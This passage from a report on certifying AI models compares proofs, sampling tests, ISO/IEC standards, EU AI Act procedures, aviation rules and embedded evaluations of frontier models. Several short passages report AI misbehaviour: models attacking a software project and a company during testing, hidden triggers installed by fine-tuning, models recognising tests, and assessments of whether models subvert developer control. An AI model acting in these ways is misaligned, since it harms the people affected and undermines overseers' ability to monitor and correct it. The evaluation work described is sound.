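An assessor can prove which model a quantized version came from. Schnabl and colleagues have the sealed environment quantize the model and sign the fingerprints of both versions. This doesn't show that the two behave alike. The quantized Llama model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the higher-precision version, which also had a different context size. Equivalence proofs, such as the bounds from Debbas and colleagues, can transfer a finding between small networks, but nobody has proved useful bounds of this kind for a large language model.

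The assessor can sometimes reuse part of a sampling test, provided the developer didn't use the test messages to make the new version of the model. If the new version gives exactly the same reply to a message, the earlier mark still applies, so the graders only have to mark the replies that changed. This saves a lot of work after a minor software update, but little after a larger change. If two versions choose the same token at 86.3% of positions, and the mismatches are independent, only about 5% of 20-token replies will be identical.

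New tools can take the system outside what the certificate covers. If the clinic lets the model send emails, for example, the filter's guarantee covers only emails that pass through it. A proof that the committed model wrote an email also doesn't show that the information in it was genuine. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proof systems cover only the model's calculation, so a dishonest provider could invent the results of a database search and pass them to the certified model.

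## What certification bodies attest in practice

A certification body applies requirements that a standards committee or a legislature has already written, so it has less freedom than the clinic's assessor had to choose what to claim and how to test it. For AI, most of those requirements concern how a company works, so a developer can hold a valid certificate even if no outsider has measured how often its model fails.

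### Testing, inspection, certification and accreditation

Conformity assessment covers several activities, and the ISO/IEC 17000 family of standards has separate rules for each:

- *Testing* (ISO/IEC 17025) measures a characteristic by a fixed procedure. A laboratory might count how many of 3,000 replies contain a patient's name.
- *Inspection* (ISO/IEC 17020) compares an object with requirements, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. An inspector might read part of a training set to see whether its documentation is accurate.
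- *Validation and verification* (ISO/IEC 17029) check a claim that someone else has made, such as a developer's published accuracy figure.
- *Certification* is a third party's written assurance, which it gives after reviewing evidence from activities like these.
- *Accreditation* applies the same idea to the assessors. An accreditation body, usually with government authority, vouches that a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial.

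Kuch and Kirmes explain that accreditation lets countries accept each other's assessments, so a company doesn't have to pay for the same one in every market. This works only if two laboratories that test the same product get comparable results. A developer's own test can be well engineered and still not meet that condition. If two laboratories each collected their own patient messages to test the clinic's model, they could find different failure rates even if neither made a mistake. Kuch and Kirmes raise the possibility of standard synthetic test sets. These would make results comparable, but developers could train their models on them, and the invented messages might not resemble what patients write.

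Certificates also differ in their object. For the clinic, the wording might be:

- *Product:* "This version of the model names a patient in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies."
- *Process:* "The developer tests every release on 3,000 new messages before patients can use it."
- *Management system:* "The developer has staff, targets and records for controlling the risk of leaks, and corrects the problems it finds."

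Only the product certificate describes the model's replies. A developer could earn either of the other certificates with a model that leaks often, as long as the developer runs the tests or records the leaks and responds to them.

For deep neural networks, Kuch and Kirmes expect assessors to rely on indirect evidence, mainly audits of the management system and monitoring of the product in use. They call management-system certificates "the only trust anchor available" for such networks. That undervalues sampling, which can bound a failure rate without any understanding of the network. But a laboratory can't fail a model until someone sets a threshold, and the lack of thresholds is a large part of their complaint.

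Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, also expect certification to rest mainly on analysing how companies build their systems. Their paper, *AI Certification: Empirical Investigations into Possible Cul-De-Sacs and Ways Forward*, summarises two German studies. In one, companies often asked for clearly defined performance thresholds. They treated a catalogue of about 160 pages as the de facto standard, but it was designed for final assessments and was of little help during development. The other study, based on 15 interviews with experts, concluded that tools for explaining a model's decisions can reveal errors such as bias but can't establish whether the model is safe to use. The experts had more hope for formal verification and for systems whose decisions are transparent by design.

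### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main management-system standard for AI. An organisation that adopts it must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, monitor results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists controls, such as keeping records of where data came from, and the organisation may omit a control if it justifies the omission in writing. An auditor from a certification body then interviews staff and checks a sample of the organisation's records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits during that time.

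Suppose one developer sets itself a limit of one leak in 50 replies, measures one in 60, records the result and has a manager approve it. An auditor may find nothing wrong. Another developer, whose model never leaks, would fail the audit if it kept no records of its tests.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers a management system. The certificate names an organisation and a range of activities, but no set of weights. Eighteen months after the announcement, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The attack doesn't show that the auditors made a mistake, because they had made no claim about what a later model would do.

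Such a certificate can still support part of a claim about a model. The clinic's sample certificate depends on the assumption that the weights, instructions, filter and databases stay as the assessor found them. A developer with reliable change records is more likely to notice when that assumption fails. The audit is evidence for the assumption, but it can't replace the 3,744 test replies used to estimate the leak rate.

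### The European procedure

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system can be sold. High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and systems for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The clinic's model would probably not count as high-risk unless it also helped with diagnosis or decided which emergency patients to treat first.

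For most of the listed purposes, the provider assesses itself under a procedure called internal control. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, takes these steps:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It compares its technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security.
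3. It checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU law.

ISO/IEC calls this a first-party declaration. A buyer may not notice the difference between this and an outside assessment, because the product carries the same mark in both cases, with the assessor's identification number added after an outside assessment.

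A national authority designates the outside assessor, called a notified body. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need one unless they fully apply the European standards or specifications written for the Act. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedure in their own laws, which often requires a notified body too.

As Kuch and Kirmes describe it, the notified body audits the provider's quality management system and inspects the technical documentation. The Act also gives it access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It can ask for the trained model and its parameters only when other checks have proved insufficient. A proof about a network generally requires the weights, so under this procedure an assessor could attempt one only as a last resort.

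The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but doesn't give a number for either. Providers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand, and state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The provider of the hiring software could choose a 5% error limit and a competitor 10%, and each would have to argue that its limit suits the purpose. Under Levy and Perl's two-stage proposal, a public authority would set the limit instead.

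A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore describe future updates, such as monthly retraining, in the original assessment and make them without a new assessment. The original assessment still applies legally after such an update, even though a failure rate measured on the old weights may no longer be accurate.

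Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the computation of the original training. If a model with 100 billion parameters took 10^25 calculations to train, fine-tuning it on 50,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take about 3 × 10^19 calculations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the limit. That much fine-tuning may be enough to install a hidden trigger, so the amount of computation is a poor guide to whether earlier test results still apply.

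A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU then formally recognises. Companies that follow one are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management systems, which again concern process. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

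### Whether any standard sets a failure rate

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the AI Act sets a maximum failure rate for models. The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to check, for example, whether a network's output stays stable within a region of inputs or which outputs it can reach. An assessor can use the second part to describe a proof in standard terms, but has to get the size of the region and the acceptable result elsewhere.

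Bernhard Nessler, Thomas Doms and Sepp Hochreiter argued in 2023, in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, that this omission makes European conformity assessment misleading. Doms worked for TÜV Austria, a certification company. They want every assessment to include three elements:

- a definition of the application domain that is precise enough for someone to draw random samples from it;
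- a minimum performance, set according to the risk;
- a statistically valid test on independent random samples.

The clinic's rate claim already has this form, with patients' messages as the domain and 1 leak in 1,000 replies as the limit. Defining the domain is the hardest decision, and the proposal is right to require it, since nobody can draw a random sample from "general use". A developer who can't describe the domain would have to narrow the product's purpose before anyone could certify it.

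Attackers and evaluation awareness still limit what such a test can show. These problems matter less for a classifier that inspects parts on a factory line, because its inputs are easier to define and it cannot pick up cues that it is being tested.

At least one industry already certifies a numerical error rate for products that often contain neural networks. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, certifies fingerprint and face recognition products. Accredited laboratories test each product on volunteers, and the product may accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 attempts. With 245 volunteers, a laboratory can form 29,890 pairs of different people, close to the 30,000 error-free tests needed to support such a claim at 95% confidence. The pairs aren't fully independent, because each volunteer appears in 244 of them. Grading is easy because the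 laboratory always knows whether two samples came from the same person, whereas an assessor can't be as certain whether a free-form reply identifies a patient.

### Aviation

Aviation regulators apply the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours to a function of the aircraft, and don't assign a failure probability to the software that performs it. The limit is therefore a weaker model for AI than it seems. DO-178C, the industry's software standard, sets five levels according to how serious a failure would be, and states that reaching a level doesn't imply any failure rate. At the highest level, developers have to meet 71 objectives, such as tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and the certifier checks that they have. Littlewood and Strigini's calculations explain why nobody tests software directly against the one-in-a-billion limit.

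The objectives fit neural networks badly. At the highest level, tests must exercise every decision in the program and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. In a typical network's program, one short loop does all the multiplications and one routine applies the ReLU to every unit. A few inputs can exercise all of this code, but the network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights, which code coverage does not measure.

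The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance", in which the applicant first defines the conditions in which the network will operate, such as ranges of altitude, weather and lighting. The applicant must then show that the data cover those conditions, keep the test data separate from the training data, and estimate how much worse the network may perform on new data. After converting the network for the aircraft's hardware, the applicant verifies it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not those that act on their own.

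The aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have worked on a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. It concerns networks whose training ends before they go into service, which avoids the problem of a product that changes after approval. Like DO-178C, it is a standard for the development process, and following it doesn't prove that a network has any given property on every input.

However, proof can meet some of the objectives. In a 2023 report on formal methods for learning assurance, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace used a network that estimates a bearing's remaining life from sensor readings. They considered properties such as stability (a little sensor noise must not change the estimate by more than a stated amount) and monotonicity (signs of greater damage must not increase the estimated life). The network is small enough for existing verifiers. As with the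 vancomycin controller, the proofs don't show that the network's estimates are accurate, since a network that always gave the same estimate would pass both checks.

### Who assesses frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, don't go through the European procedure for high-risk systems or receive a CE mark. The AI Act sets separate duties for their developers, such as evaluating and reducing serious risks. Outsiders have made most of their attestations about these models under voluntary agreements with the developers.

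In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's access to each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

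Both Anthropic and OpenAI announced closer arrangements that autumn. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company, observe models during training and speak directly to employees. Their tasks include checking that the company keeps its safety commitments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model can't do this job, because a model may cause harm inside the company long before its release and much of the risk depends on whether the company monitors it properly. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and deception, cites the attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development than such tests take place.

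#### Anthropic's agreements

Six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, whose specialist AI business will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment.

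METR faced broader restrictions in its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published in November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it said its redactions removed material that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

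Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full text, and the company declined. In a second letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Byrne asked to see it in confidence by 11 December. A developer may have good reason to keep information from competitors, but that reason doesn't necessarily apply to a reader who agrees not to publish it.

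METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The first finding is an expert judgement on the company's situation, the second concerns a threshold that the company wrote, and neither sets a bound on how often a model misbehaves.

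#### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces work with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Transluce details its own six-week project in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Kind of claim it can support |
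|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Behaviour, and the quality of monitoring |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of monitoring planned | Behaviour in the records it samples |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and the exploiting of flawed scoring | Quality of the company's tests |
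| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly findings for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's project comes closest to an attestation of behaviour. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. One claim the team will examine is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An assessor could in principle check this from complete logs, because it covers a finite set of past events. Another claim is that strong tests don't provoke subversion. Finding no subversion in those tests is only as informative as their detection rate, and it is weaker evidence still if the models recognise that they are being tested.

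The terms let OpenAI ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo Research may report the refusal. If OpenAI does attest, that part of the report rests on OpenAI's own declaration rather than on independent verification.

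Critics question whether the assessors have enough access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research's team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge.

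The restriction on conversations affects some claims more than others. An assessor can measure a failure rate with the model, the inputs and a grader, without the company's internal messages, but checking whether the company follows its own rules requires people who can point out where practice differs from the documents.

#### Control over publication and funding

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Participation is also voluntary. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. A public record of voluntary assessments may therefore omit models that developers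 chose not to submit.

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Clients normally pay for ordinary certification too, but an accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial, and can withdraw its accreditation. Embedded evaluators have no comparable supervisor, and Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

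### State audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits. Its law, SB 315, is the first US state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law resembles California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires developers to publish their frameworks for managing serious risks but lets them choose most of the contents.

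An audit against such a framework mainly attests that the developer followed it. If the developer has committed to selling a model only after 3,000 tests have produced no leak, the auditor can check the test records, and a pass indirectly supports a claim about the model's behaviour. If the developer has committed only to "assess privacy risks before release", it can pass by making the assessment, whatever the leak rate. The audit's value therefore depends on how precisely the developer wrote its commitments, and a developer that expects an audit has a reason to write them vaguely.

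### How the schemes compare

Many schemes combine several kinds of evidence, so the table sorts them by the kind their main conclusion depends on. The two entries under proof are a method and a case study, neither of which is a certification scheme by itself.

| Main basis | Scheme | Who vouches | What the claim concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Whoever applies the method | A network's outputs over a stated set of inputs |
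| Proof | EASA and Collins Aerospace case study | The applicant, with review by the regulator | Stability and monotonicity of one small network |
| Sampling | Proposal by Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter | A third party | Failure rate in a defined domain |
| Sampling | FIDO biometric certification | A certification programme, using accredited laboratories | Rate of accepting the wrong person |
| Sampling, with expert judgement | Apollo Research's and METR's assessments at OpenAI | Outside evaluators, under agreed limits | Behaviour in selected tests and records |
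| Inspection of process | ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited certification body | The organisation's management system |
| Inspection of process | AI Act, notified body | A designated third party | Quality management and technical documentation, with tests if needed |
| Inspection of process | EASA learning assurance | The regulator | Development and verification of the network |
| Inspection of process, with expert judgement | METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | An outside evaluator | The company's reasoning about risk and its own threshold |
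| Inspection of process | Illinois audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | Mainly adherence to the developer's framework |
| Declaration | AI Act, internal control | The provider | Conformity with the Act |
| Declaration | Frameworks under California's SB 53 | The developer | How the company says it manages serious risks |
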